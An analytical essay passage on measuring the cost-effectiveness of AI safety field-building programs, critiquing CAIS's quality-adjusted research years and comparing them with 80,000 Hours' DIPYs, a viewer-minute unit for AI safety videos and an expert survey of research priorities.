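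This brings the camp within a factor of about two of MLSS, but the two figures still don't measure the same thing. Holton's conversion doesn't rate research topics, the most important adjustment in the CAIS models, and treats any year of AI safety research as a year on adversarial robustness. The figure of 40 would become 400 if the camp moved people from irrelevant topics to ones that CAIS rates at 10, and zero if it moved them to topics rated at 0. The projects in that edition ranged from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, to copyright litigation, which may not count as research labor at all. Holton also made no separate allowance for ability, low productivity early in a career or people who leave AI, so his "QARY" is closer to a discounted year of a safety researcher's time.

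The exchange supports the modellers' hope for clearer disagreement. An estimate fell from 333 to 75 over a few comments, and everyone could see which two assumptions were responsible. The exchange is less encouraging about comparisons between organizations, because an interested and numerate evaluator used the unit's name without its most important weights. Scores could be compared safely only if each came with a list of the adjustments behind it.

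Holton raised another problem that shared weights would not solve. He sees MATS, the in-person research program, as a next step for many people who have been through the camp. That makes the two programs complements, and he doubts that anyone can cleanly compare their costs per researcher. Suppose someone needs both programs to enter the field and goes on to produce 5 QARYs. Without the camp there would be no career, so the camp's counterfactual effect is 5. The same is true of MATS, so the two programs are credited with a total of 10 QARYs for a career that produces 5. A funder who then cut the program with the lower score would lose the other one's result as well. Holton hoped to model how to divide money among programs in such a sequence, but a single score for each program, even a carefully calculated one, isn't enough to determine that.

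### Later use

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) urged people who held different views, or had other programs to suggest, to publish their own quantitative models. If many had done so in QARYs, each new model would have made the comparisons more useful. There is little sign that this happened, and a limited web search found no other organization that scores its programs this way. The search did not cover CAIS's own reports, so CAIS may still use the unit internally. A commenter on the student analysis asked whether the results had changed CAIS's programs and whether CAIS still relied on the approach, but got no reply in the thread.

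Apart from the modellers' own posts, one post on the same forums links to the student analysis. It is an April 2024 advertisement by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) for a co-founder of a new organization to support AI safety groups, mostly at universities. CEA described such groups as among the most promising ways to build the field, but it argued from experience with existing groups and didn't mention QARYs.

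Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, also does not appear to depend on the unit. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* begins with what it calls the multiplier effect, in which someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem almost doubles their own lifetime impact. It cites surveys and conversations in which people already in the field describe what led them there as evidence that such persuasion works.

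## The case for measuring something else

A QARY counts only research. The CAIS modellers call this the unit's most important limitation and point out that it implicitly puts no value on the labor of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. Suppose a course leads one student to study adversarial robustness and another to become a legislative aide, who later drafts a law on safety testing. The course earns QARYs only for the first student. If the aide would otherwise have become a safety researcher, the course loses QARYs by changing her choice of career, however good the law is.

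### A unit for every kind of career

This omission matters more if the field lacks people in roles other than research. One complaint from 2025 is that the talent pipeline, the courses and fellowships through which people enter AI safety, focuses too much on producing researchers. If so, a funder who ranked programs by QARYs would worsen the imbalance, because a program for future officials or managers scores zero no matter how much the field needs them.

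*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) argues that many of the people whom technical and policy organizations now hire could found or help shape a top capacity-building organization instead, and would do more good there. QARYs can capture only part of that benefit, because they count the people a founder draws into research but not those she draws into government or communications.

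A broader unit predates the QARY. In 2019, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people move into careers on what it considers the world's most pressing problems, decided to adopt discounted impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs). A DIPY is a year of work at the height of a career, adjusted for how much good the work does and discounted for delay. It resembles a QARY but is not restricted to research, so a year in government can count for more or less than a year of research on trojans, depending on what the evaluator thinks each contributes.

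DIPYs replaced a points system. 80,000 Hours recorded a "significant plan change" when someone reported shifting their career plans because of the organization and expected to have more impact as a result. Staff then rated each change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much it altered the person's impact. Points could also be negative. In a typical one-point change, someone pledged part of their income to charity. Ten such pledges were supposed to be worth about as much as one change rated 10.

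To estimate DIPYs, 80,000 Hours staff studied a few of the most valuable plan changes in depth. In the *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, Todd (2021) reported a net gain of 11 such cases, alongside 188 that met a simpler set of criteria. Under the version of these criteria used in 2022, someone had to have taken a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours.

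As of its 2022 review, 80,000 Hours had not done the in-depth studies since 2020. The person who had run its impact evaluation called the DIPY the closest the organization had come to a single measure of success, but listed serious problems with it. The figures lagged by years and took hundreds of hours to put together. Raters disagreed with one another, and even with their own earlier scores. Outsiders couldn't check the case studies because they were private. 80,000 Hours came to treat the DIPY as one piece of evidence alongside surveys and data on how people used its services. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) doesn't mention the DIPY and gives separate figures for each program, such as podcast listening hours and jobs that people found through the job board.

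An outside researcher who evaluated 80,000 Hours with donors in mind thought the impact adjustment was probably the largest source of uncertainty in a DIPY. Causes can differ in value by orders of magnitude, and a donor who believes that sending people into AI companies makes matters worse could arrive at a negative total. Defenders of the QARY can fairly reply that its narrow scope avoids some of this uncertainty. An evaluator who uses it has to compare research on trojans with research on power aversion, which is hard, but doesn't have to compare either with a year of work in a government ministry.

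On this view, a funder would use QARYs to divide a research-training budget and set the size of that budget some other way. That seems reasonable for prizes and workshops, but it works less well for programs whose graduates go into different kinds of work. If half the members of a university group go into policy, QARYs understate the group's value relative to a prize, even for a funder who agrees with every weight in the model.

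### A separate unit for videos

Another option is to give each kind of program a unit that fits it. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed one for videos, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM). They wanted to start a "GiveWell for AI safety", after the charity evaluator that publishes its spreadsheets so that donors can change the assumptions. They began with YouTube because its data was the easiest to get. The formula is

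$$\text{QAVM} = \text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

The first three terms give the total minutes that people spent watching. The other three are judgments:

- Audience quality (*Qa*) is 1 for a random member of the human population and usually falls between 0.1 and 100. An audience made up only of the US president might rate as high as a billion.
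- Fidelity (*Qf*) reflects how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. A minute of an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety, counts as 1.
- Alignment (*Qm*) runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 for the message the evaluator most wants viewers to hear and −1 for its exact opposite.

For example, a 34-minute video about AI by 80,000 Hours had 5.1 million views when 80,000 Hours published its review. If people watched a third of it on average, the default Abramovitch and Chen used where they lacked better data, the total viewing time was about 57 million minutes. The video cost about $126,000 including staff time, so each dollar bought around 450 minutes before any adjustment for quality. Setting audience quality at 4 and the other two factors at 0.5 each would leave the total unchanged, because 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 1.

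Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good AI safety channels produce roughly 150 to 300 QAVMs per dollar. They compared this with paying people the average world wage to watch, which would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and with promoting existing videos on YouTube, which would buy about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 if American viewers count three times as much as average ones. The figures for these alternatives exclude the cost of making a video, so the true gap is probably larger.

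A score depends heavily on its quality weights. Abramovitch estimated that Miles's channel had produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 32 per dollar. He gave its audience a weight of 12, which raises the figure to about 380. He based the weight largely on asking about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. That is some evidence of influence, but the people Abramovitch happened to ask may not resemble the channel's audience.

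One creator in the ranking said that the estimate of his short videos' viewing time was off by an order of magnitude, and that they had cost $8,000 rather than $24,000. With his figures, the score rose from 18 to 389 QAVMs per dollar. Abramovitch thought the cost should be $26,000, because he counted unpaid weeks at the rate the creator had asked for in a grant application. He argued that people could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. If the creator was right about viewing time and Abramovitch about cost, the score would be about 120. The creator also thought the videos' quality weight should be 1.0 rather than 0.1, which would multiply any of these scores by ten.

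Viewer-minutes may be the wrong thing to count in any case. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), the same creator quoted a commenter who suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, although the longer video would produce more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). Abramovitch replied that treating every minute alike was close enough, and that long videos are much more likely than short ones to lead to action.

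If the aim is action, though, evaluators can count actions directly. The creator pointed to a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that was almost entirely about emailing one's representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. He believed that a collaboration with a much larger channel had led to many fewer emails, despite getting about 18 times as many views. He suggested replacing minutes with successful calls to action per view, but then doubted that measure too, since some videos are only a first step toward a career change that takes years. He ended up preferring to compare videos only with others that have the same purpose, such as introducing newcomers to the topic or informing people already in the field.

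Taken far enough, this approach would give every program its own unit and leave funders no way to choose between them. Abramovitch and Chen don't want that, because they hope to eventually compare videos with training programs, policy work and research.

### The missing exchange rate

A QAVM measures attention and a QARY measures labor, so a funder who wants to compare them must decide how many QAVMs one QARY is worth. The table compares a channel that produces 200 QAVMs per dollar, or 200 million per $1 million, with four of the programs that CAIS scored. The last column shows how many QAVMs a QARY would have to be worth for the channel and the program to be equally cost-effective. If a QARY is worth fewer, the channel is the better buy.

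| Program | QARYs per $1M | Viewer-minutes per QARY at which the channel ties |
|---|---|---|
| MLSS course | 19 | 10,500,000 |
| Undergraduate Stipends | 340 | 590,000 |
| NeurIPS Workshop | 3,300 | 61,000 |
| NeurIPS Social | 29,000 | 6,900 |

A funder who valued a QARY at 100,000 viewer-minutes, or nearly 1,700 hours of watching, would rank the workshop first, the channel second and the stipends third. The funder could not use either model to judge whether 100,000 is a sensible figure.

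The CAIS modellers suggest a fixed rate, which would at least keep such choices consistent. They also suggest converting everything into a later outcome, such as influential citations or reduced risk, but that requires estimating how research affects the outcome.

A fixed rate has two weaknesses. The first is double counting, because part of a video's value is that some viewers become researchers. If the three people who credited Miles would each produce 5 QARYs that the world would otherwise lack, his channel has produced 15 QARYs for about $1 million, close to MLSS's score, from three careers that came up in conversation. A funder who added those QARYs to the value of all the viewer-minutes would count the same benefit twice. The second is that the right rate changes with supply. An hour of legislators' attention may be worth a great deal when almost none of them have heard of a problem,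 but it will be worth less once most of them have. A fixed rate is therefore safest for small decisions over a short period.

People have also begun to use the video unit without its quality weights. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* describes a paid three-month program for twenty people as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", because each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer-minutes. It also applies an average for existing channels to new creators, although Abramovitch and Chen had warned that they were measuring averages and that funders should care about what the next dollar achieves.

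### Judgment without a common unit

Bergal bases her argument for capacity-building on surveys and personal histories rather than a unit such as the quality-adjusted research year. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. The question was open-ended, so people could answer "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", but 60% named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%.

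This is good evidence that such programs matter to the people who stay in the field, but much weaker evidence about which program deserves the next grant. The survey didn't cover people who attended the same events but didn't stay in the field, and its results don't account for cost. Six respondents named the Atlas Fellowship and six named MATS, which doesn't show that the two were equally good value.

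The personal histories better show what a sum of research years leaves out. Aric Floyd met Chana Messinger while he was teaching at the Atlas Fellowship, the program with the lowest score in the CAIS table. They worked well together there and in a later program, so when 80,000 Hours started making videos, she brought him in. He now hosts the channel that released the video with 5.1 million views. The CAIS model counts research by Atlas's high school students but not working relationships between its staff. Another of Bergal's examples is Marius, who took part in MATS. He concluded that nobody was building tests for deceptive alignment (roughly, an AI system that only pretends to share its developers' goals) and founded Apollo to build them. If the model scores him as one researcher, it omits any work his colleagues do because Apollo exists.

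The modellers accept that their calculations leave out interactions, threshold effects and diffuse benefits of this kind. But someone judging programs case by case has trouble with them too. Nobody could have predicted the Atlas story when the program applied for funding, and any gathering of capable people will produce a few such stories. They favor Atlas over a cheaper program only if Atlas produces more of them per dollar, and a collection of successes can't show that.

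Bergal writes that she has no rigorous method for comparing capacity-building with direct work, and offers her own intuitions and those of colleagues. When she asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, a technical research group, he described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more safety research done. He found it very unclear which was better, though he thought MATS was at least competitive. Her team nevertheless has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers, so the foundation has already weighed capacity-building against direct work.

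Case studies can also mislead the people who write them. Ajeya Cotra of Coefficient Giving contacted some of the people behind 80,000 Hours' best results and asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Several gave the organization much less credit than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, she estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organization's effect on the plan changes it tracked by a factor of two, and five of the top-rated cases failed the stricter standard it then adopted.

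Judgment has an advantage over the QARY formula when a program might do harm. Bergal worries about projects that misrepresent the main ideas to a broad audience, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who damage the field, and she mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A grantmaker can turn down an application for any of these reasons. The formula has no term for these harms, although an evaluator could add a penalty by hand.

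### When people aim for the score

A model that is harmless as a rough guide can do damage once organizers know that funders will judge them by it. For example, the NeurIPS Social costs roughly $9 per attendee beyond its fixed costs, and the model estimates that it produces half a QARY per attendee on average. An organizer who wanted a better score would therefore try to attract more people, perhaps just by offering better snacks. People who came for the snacks would change their research less than the other attendees, but the score would reflect this only if someone measured it.

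Professors are even more tempting. Each one counts as ten scientists, or a hundred engineers. If a professor's research shifts as much as anyone else's, adding 0.05 to its average relevance, one invitation brings in

10 × 0.05 × 4.3 = 2.2 QARYs.

An engineer with the same shift would add 0.02. Inviting more professors isn't a distortion if they are that valuable and that easy to influence. But a professor with students and grants tied to a topic may be harder to influence than a first-year PhD student, and an organizer who wants a higher score has no reason to find out. The topic ratings create a similar temptation, because calling a competition "power aversion" instead of "trojans" multiplies its score even if the entrants do much the same work.

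There seems to be no documented case of this with QARYs, which may only mean that few people have used them. The nearest case is the points system at 80,000 Hours. In 2017 the organization aimed both to triple its points for the year and to produce more plan changes rated 10. The points didn't properly reflect the value of those larger changes, which took one to three years to appear, and the projects it had planned were better suited to producing one-point changes. It dropped the target halfway through the year. 80,000 Hours later judged that if it had thought more about the metric, it could have turned earlier to specialist content instead of improving its career guide and general articles. It also admitted that it had focused on plan changes and paid too little attention to its effects on the culture of effective altruism, which might matter more in the long run.

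80,000 Hours found that many donors had no use for the points, and that the points often didn't help staff set priorities either. Two years earlier it had concluded, as a defender of common units could, that the weights were at fault, and had added the buckets for 100 and 1,000 points.

Giving up a common unit doesn't remove the problem, because organizations still need some number to watch. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, the 80,000 Hours newsletter grew from about 279,000 subscribers to 563,000. Over roughly the same period, the organization spent $4.8 million on online advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, and the results on average met or beat its expectations. In 2025 an impact analysis suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as the organization wanted, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1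 million.

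## Can different kinds of research and researcher share one scale?

CAIS put research topics and types of researcher on one scale with a handful of weights.

| Weight | Research topic | Type of researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Power aversion | |
| 10 | Trojans | Professor |
| 1 | Adversarial robustness | Research scientist |
| 0.1 | Other research by entrants to the trojans prize | Engineer, PhD student |
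| 0 | Topics that CAIS considers to have limited relevance to safety | |

Every nonzero weight is a power of ten, which suggests CAIS was guessing to the nearest order of magnitude. If so, a weight of 10 could stand for anything from about 3 to 30. A year of a professor's work on trojans is counted as 100 QARYs by multiplying two such weights, so the figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 1,000.

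### Whose weights they are

The topic weights are CAIS's own judgment, and several readers asked what the numbers were based on. One asked about the basis for the researcher weights, and which critical inputs came from CAIS's views and which from evidence the programs had gathered. Nobody replied to that comment in the thread. Another reader asked how the modellers had estimated changes of topic. After learning that the estimates combined practitioners' beliefs with CAIS's ratings, this reader said the approach was fine for turning a group's intuitions into decisions, but not obviously of much use to anyone else. I think that's a fair description of the scores, though an outsider can still run the same code with different weights.

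CAIS also published a spreadsheet of parameter values, with a tab called "Tricky Concept Dictionary" for the most contentious ones. The same reader couldn't make much sense of the spreadsheet, but hadn't tried very hard.

The fullest defense of a researcher weight comes from oliver z, who wrote that valuing the average scientist at about ten times the average PhD student at graduation seemed consistent with how selective scientist jobs are. The average scientist probably also has more than ten times as many citations. But the weight is supposed to compare an hour of work now, and citations build up over a career, so an established scientist would have far more than a new graduate even if their current work were equally good. The comment contains no explanation of why a professor counts as ten scientists.

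### How much a topic weight matters

The Trojan Detection Challenge shows how topic weights affect a score. In the model, the prize shifts 2% of non-engineer entrants' research to trojans, which raises the average relevance of their research from 5.05 to 5.15. Half of that 2% was already on trojans, so only 1% of the total changes topic. The gain is therefore 1% of the difference between the weight for trojans (10) and the weight for the entrants' other work (0.1), or 0.099.

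Someone with other views can put them into the same sum:

| View | Trojans | Other work | Gain in average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Trojans matter only a little more than the standard | 2 | 0.1 | 0.019 |
| Trojans matter enormously | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Both kinds of work are equally good | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The other work is better | 10 | 100 | −0.9 |

In the last row the prize does harm because it draws people away from something more useful. The same sensitivity explains why the modellers find that plausible views of relevance can change a result a thousandfold. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* points out that a 1% chance of moving someone from a topic worth 0 to one worth 1,000 has the same expected value as a certain move from 0 to 10. In response to the worry that results depend so heavily on these views,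 the modellers say they are "heartened" that the models make the effect of each view clear.

A disputed weight often cancels out, which strengthens the reply. The prize and the scientist baseline are both about trojans. If trojans are worth 2 instead of 10, the prize falls from 390 QARYs per $1 million to roughly 75 and the scientist falls from 170 to 34, so the prize remains a little over twice as cost-effective. Two funders who strongly disagree about trojans could therefore agree on which of these to fund. They will still disagree about trojans versus power aversion, where the weights don't cancel, and about whether either program is worth its cost.

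Cancellation also requires the programs to change people's topics by similar amounts. One of the modellers argued that relevance mattered little to the ranking of the professional programs, because its estimated effects differed between programs by a factor of about two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about twenty. The reader who had asked about changes of topic pointed out that the factor of two was itself an estimate. If workshops changed a hundred times as many people's topics as socials did, or the reverse, the ranking would change.

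### The trouble with averaging opinions

A natural response to disagreement is to ask several experts and take the average. With ratios, this can go badly wrong.

Suppose one expert thinks an hour on interpretability is worth ten hours on adversarial robustness, and another thinks the reverse. If adversarial robustness is the standard, their ratings for interpretability are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so interpretability looks about five times as good. If interpretability is the standard instead, their ratings for adversarial robustness are 0.1 and 10, and the same average makes adversarial robustness look about five times as good, even though neither expert has changed their mind.

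In general, if *X* is the uncertain value of one topic divided by the value of another, then

$$E[X] \times E[1/X] \geq 1,$$

with equality only when there is no uncertainty about *X*. In the example the product is 5.05 × 5.05, or about 25. Averaging favors whatever isn't the standard, and the more people disagree about a topic, the bigger the advantage. For QARYs this means that a controversial topic will tend to look better than adversarial robustness simply because adversarial robustness has the fixed weight. The same thing happens to a single evaluator who is torn between two views.

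(The 5.05 in the Trojan Detection Challenge is the same arithmetic but doesn't have this problem. It averages over what people actually work on, with one set of weights, instead of over opinions about the weights.)

Writers on moral weights, meaning how much an animal's suffering counts relative to a human's, call this the two-envelopes problem. The name comes from a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another. Someone holding one envelope reasons that the other contains either double or half as much, an average of 1.25 times as much, so they should swap. After swapping, they would have the same reason to swap back. Similarly, suppose a chicken's pain is equally likely to count as much as a human's or a hundredth as much. The chicken's pain then averages about 0.5 times the human's. But if the chicken's pain is the unit, the human's averages about 50, which would make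 the chicken's worth about 0.02 times the human's.

One remedy is to take the geometric mean, which for 10 and 0.1 is 1 whichever topic is the standard. But a single rating of zero makes the mean zero, and CAIS rates many topics at zero. The geometric mean also gives little weight to small chances of very large value. If three experts rate a topic at 1,000, 1 and 1, the geometric mean is 10, while the ordinary average is 334. A funder who cares about expected value may not want to discount the high rating so heavily.

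Another option is to have each expert estimate both topics in an outside unit, such as the reduction in extinction risk per hour of work, and to average those estimates before taking any ratio. If the first expert says 10 for interpretability and 1 for the other topic, and the second says 1 and 10, the topics tie. If the second expert thinks research of any kind does a hundred times less, and says 0.01 and 0.1, the averages are about 5 and 0.55. Interpretability is then rated about nine times as valuable, because the expert with the larger estimates has most of the influence on the averages. That weighting may be correct, but this method requires absolute estimates of risk, which the QARY was designed to avoid.

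Some writers on moral weights would use humans as the fixed point, on the grounds that people know human experience directly. I don't see a research topic that could serve the same purpose. Nobody directly knows the value of an hour of work on adversarial robustness, and experts disagree about that too.

A funder can also score each program separately under each view instead of averaging across views. If a program does well under all of them, the funder doesn't need to weight the views. Otherwise, the funder could give each view a share of the budget, but would then pay for some work that half the experts consider nearly worthless.

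### What a survey of experts can supply

The CAIS weights come from one organization, so other views would help. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent rated only the areas in categories they chose as matching their expertise.

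Each rating measured agreement with a statement on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The tractability statement was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The "promise" score is the product of the two average ratings, with a maximum of 25. The table shows a selection of the 76 areas left after removing 29 with too few ratings.

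| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 36 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 52 |
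| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 |
| Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 76 |

Two of these areas include trojans, also known as backdoors, and both rank above adversarial robustness to perturbations (small changes to an input that fool a model). This order matches CAIS's, but the gap seems much smaller, since 14.06 is only about 1.4 times 9.75, whereas CAIS has a factor of ten.

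Using 1.4 as a relevance weight would be a mistake, though, because strong agreement that an area is important doesn't show how many hours of other work an hour in that area is worth. Scores can only run from 1 to 25, so the survey could never show a ratio above 25, even if every respondent believed that one area was a thousand times better than another. The highest score given is less than five times the lowest. The survey helps rank the areas but gives almost no information about how much better one is than another, which a QARY depends on.

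Even the order of the areas is uncertain. Four people rated each of the three areas closest to adversarial robustness and trojans. If one of the four had rated perturbations two points higher on both questions, its score would have been 13.1, and it would have ranked around 44th instead of 65th. Different areas also had different raters, so the ranking partly reflects how readily people agree with statements about their own specialty. O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether the respondents, who were anonymous, favored their own research.

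Raters agreed much more in some areas than in others. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities, and the variance of their ratings was only 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability. For building verifiable and robust AI architectures, which twelve people rated, the variances were 2.63 and 2.97. A variance of 2.97 means that the tractability ratings were typically about 1.7 points from their mean of 3.33, on a scale only four points wide, so the mean probably describes hardly anyone's view.

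The survey rated importance and tractability separately, which the word "relevance" can conflate. Access control and interface hardening scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, so respondents thought it mattered a lot but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes a similar split. It announces a paper, written with the research organization RAND and informed by more than 20 experts, that ranks priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective were shared foundations such as assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important tended to need deep technical research or action by governments or large institutions. A relevance weight is the value of an hour of work, so it has to reflect both how much the problem matters and how much the work can achieve. An evaluator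 who rates a topic at 100 because the problem is grave, without considering what an hour of work achieves, has misread the definition.

A survey for this purpose would ask each respondent to trade hours on one topic for hours on another, as health economists ask people to trade years of life. Respondents would have to compare topics outside their own field, something O'Brien and colleagues sensibly discouraged.

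### Ten students for one scientist

The researcher weights are also a problem. A PhD student's weight jumps from 0.1 to an average of about 0.67 at graduation, though graduating doesn't make someone nearly seven times better at research. Much of the jump comes from the few graduates who become professors.

The formula also multiplies researcher type by ability and productivity, which makes sense only if the three measure different things, and they probably overlap. An hour from a student midway through a PhD counts as roughly 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (researcher type), or a twentieth of a scientist's. But inexperience is presumably a large part of why students have a weight of 0.1, so the formula probably counts it twice. Similarly, if scientists count for more because the job is selective, then the weight for their type already includes some ability. The formula therefore undervalues a very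 able student, because her weight for researcher type is based on students who are typically less able.

The weight given to students determines which of the two baselines scores higher. The PhD student, with ten times average ability, scores 35 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 170 for the scientist. If students had a weight of 0.5, the student would score about 175, roughly level with the scientist. At a weight of 1, the student would score about 350, roughly twice the scientist's score.

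A fixed weight also implies that ten students can always replace one scientist, and a hundred engineers one professor. On the CAIS weights, a professor with ten PhD students supplies 10 units and the students supply 1 in total, so losing every student would reduce the lab's output by only 9%. Most people who have worked in such a lab would expect a far larger loss. The professor's 10 may be meant to include what the students do under supervision, but then some of the students' work is counted twice when a program attracts them and the professor to the same event.

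When researchers complement one another, the right weight depends on how many of each there already are. As a simple illustration, let a field's output be

$$Y = \sqrt{S \times E},$$

where *S* is the number of scientists and *E* the number of engineers. One more engineer is then worth *S*/*E* of one more scientist. In a field with 10 scientists and 100 engineers, that comes to 0.1, the CAIS weight. If programs then recruited 90 more scientists and no engineers, an engineer would be worth as much as a scientist, and anyone still using 0.1 would keep funding the wrong people. The real relationship is surely messier than a square root. For a program that adds a handful of people, though, a fixed weight does little harm as long as it was right to start with.

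### The hundredth researcher on a topic

A QARY has the same value whether three people or three hundred work on a topic. The model includes diminishing returns only in recruitment, where each extra dollar spent on a program brings in fewer participants than the last.

This is hard to reconcile with the modellers' own case for preferring early research. They argue that good work makes much more difference while a topic is neglected, and illustrate this by comparing an imagined field of 3 researchers with one of 300. The same argument applies to two topics at a single moment. If every doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount of value, the next person to join a topic with 3 people adds over 80 times as much as the next to join one with 300. That ratio is nearly as large as the gap between adversarial robustness and power aversion.

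A high relevance weight may partly mean that few people work on the topic yet, in which case the weight should fall as more join. Suppose that 50 people work on trojans, that an hour of the next researcher's work has a relevance weight of 10, and that each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same value. Four more researchers would then add 38 units a year, close to the 40 given by a fixed weight of 10. Fifty more would add about 350, but the fixed weight would give 500.

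A single prize or social event is too small to meaningfully change how crowded a research topic is. But many funders and organizations are expanding at once, and together they do change it, even though each can reasonably treat its own program as small. Weights from 2023 could be well out of date for this reason alone.

A Global Priorities Project proposal for modelling the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work included diminishing returns. It also made the best kind of work depend on when human-level AI arrives, with direct safety work preferable if it arrives soon, and theory and building up capability more important if it is distant. This approach is probably more accurate than a fixed list of weights, but it would need many more estimates, including how fast returns fall on each topic and how likely each scenario is.

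### Research that does harm

The lowest relevance in the CAIS weights is zero, so they can count research as useless but not as harmful. Some safety research might do harm, for example by helping developers build more capable systems sooner. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, several of them at CAIS, compared models' results on safety benchmarks with their results on general capability tests. More capable models did better on many of the safety benchmarks. A researcher who raises a model's score on one of these benchmarks may therefore have made the model more capable without making it any safer relative to its abilities.

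This suggests that a topic's name is a poor guide to its relevance, because two people who both work on "safety" may be doing different things. It doesn't show that the research was harmful, since a benchmark can track capability and still measure something worth having, and general progress may reduce some kinds of accident.

The survey respondents raised similar concerns. One worried that the top-ranked area, which includes forecasting what larger models will be able to do, might enable dual-use advances that offset its benefits, and suggested supporting independent researchers and academic labs. Others liked the idea of tools to monitor AI agents but noted the overlap with surveillance, and wanted funding to favor monitoring outside direct government control. In both cases the harm depends on who does the work and who controls it, which a single weight per topic can't reflect.

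The formula can take negative weights for harmful research. If a topic has a net relevance of −2, a scientist who spends a year on it produces −2 QARYs and a professor produces −20, so a program on that topic does more harm if it recruits professors instead of scientists. Negative weights can also raise a program's score. If the Trojan Detection Challenge's entrants would otherwise have done work with a relevance of −5, the gain in average relevance would be 0.15 instead of 0.099, because it would include the harm the prize prevented. An evaluator who sets the relevance of all harmful work to zero could therefore overrate one program and underrate another.

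### Adversarial robustness as the standard

The choice of standard doesn't affect how a single evaluator ranks programs at one time. Using trojans instead would divide every score by ten but keep the order the same. The choice matters when people average their opinions or compare scores from different years.

Adversarial robustness has changed as a research area since 2023. O'Brien and colleagues list perturbations separately from jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which someone words an input so that a language model ignores its restrictions or follows a stranger's instructions. They also list a third area, adversarial training for more robust alignment. All three could be called adversarial robustness, and their scores range from 9.75 to 13.68, with adversarial training the highest. An evaluator in 2026 who sets "adversarial robustness" to 1 should therefore say which one they mean.

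If the standard becomes more valuable, every other topic appears less valuable. Suppose an hour of research on adversarial robustness is now worth three times what it was in 2023, while an hour on trojans is worth the same. The relevance of trojans falls from 10 to 3.3, and the scientist's year falls from 84 QARYs to 28 for the same work.

The modellers expected the weights to change over time. They wrote in 2023 that research on power-seeking and deception would become even more relevant once AI agents built on language models were established. On that view, the weight of 100 for power aversion should have risen by now, unless adversarial robustness has gained just as much relevance.

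Economists deal with a similar problem in prices by measuring them against a base year. An evaluator could likewise define the standard as an hour of research on perturbations as practiced in July 2023. That would keep the unit constant, but later evaluators would have to compare the research of their own time with work that fewer and fewer researchers still do.

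## Can a program's counterfactual effect be known?

Every QARY score includes a guess about what participants would have worked on without the program. For the professional programs, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) asked people with direct experience of them to estimate how participants' research would divide among topics without the program and after it. The modellers then used CAIS's relevance weights to calculate the average relevance of the research in each case. The difference between the two averages is the program's effect on relevance.

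The modellers then adjusted the answers to make them consistent with one another and to settle differences between CAIS staff and outside practitioners. In *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, they admit that most inputs came second-hand "following a short moment of thought", and that they redefined some inputs after the practitioners had answered. They don't consider the method robust. In a later comment, one of them said they would rather survey participants before and after a program, and that better methods might well give different numbers.

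The modellers guessed the effect of the NeurIPS Workshop, where CAIS gave awards to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk to the appendix of their paper. They thought it plausible that these awards, along with the usual influence of a workshop, moved the authors' later research slightly toward topics CAIS cares about. This mechanism is reasonable, but the modellers do not report how many authors later changed topic.

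### A social at $15 a head

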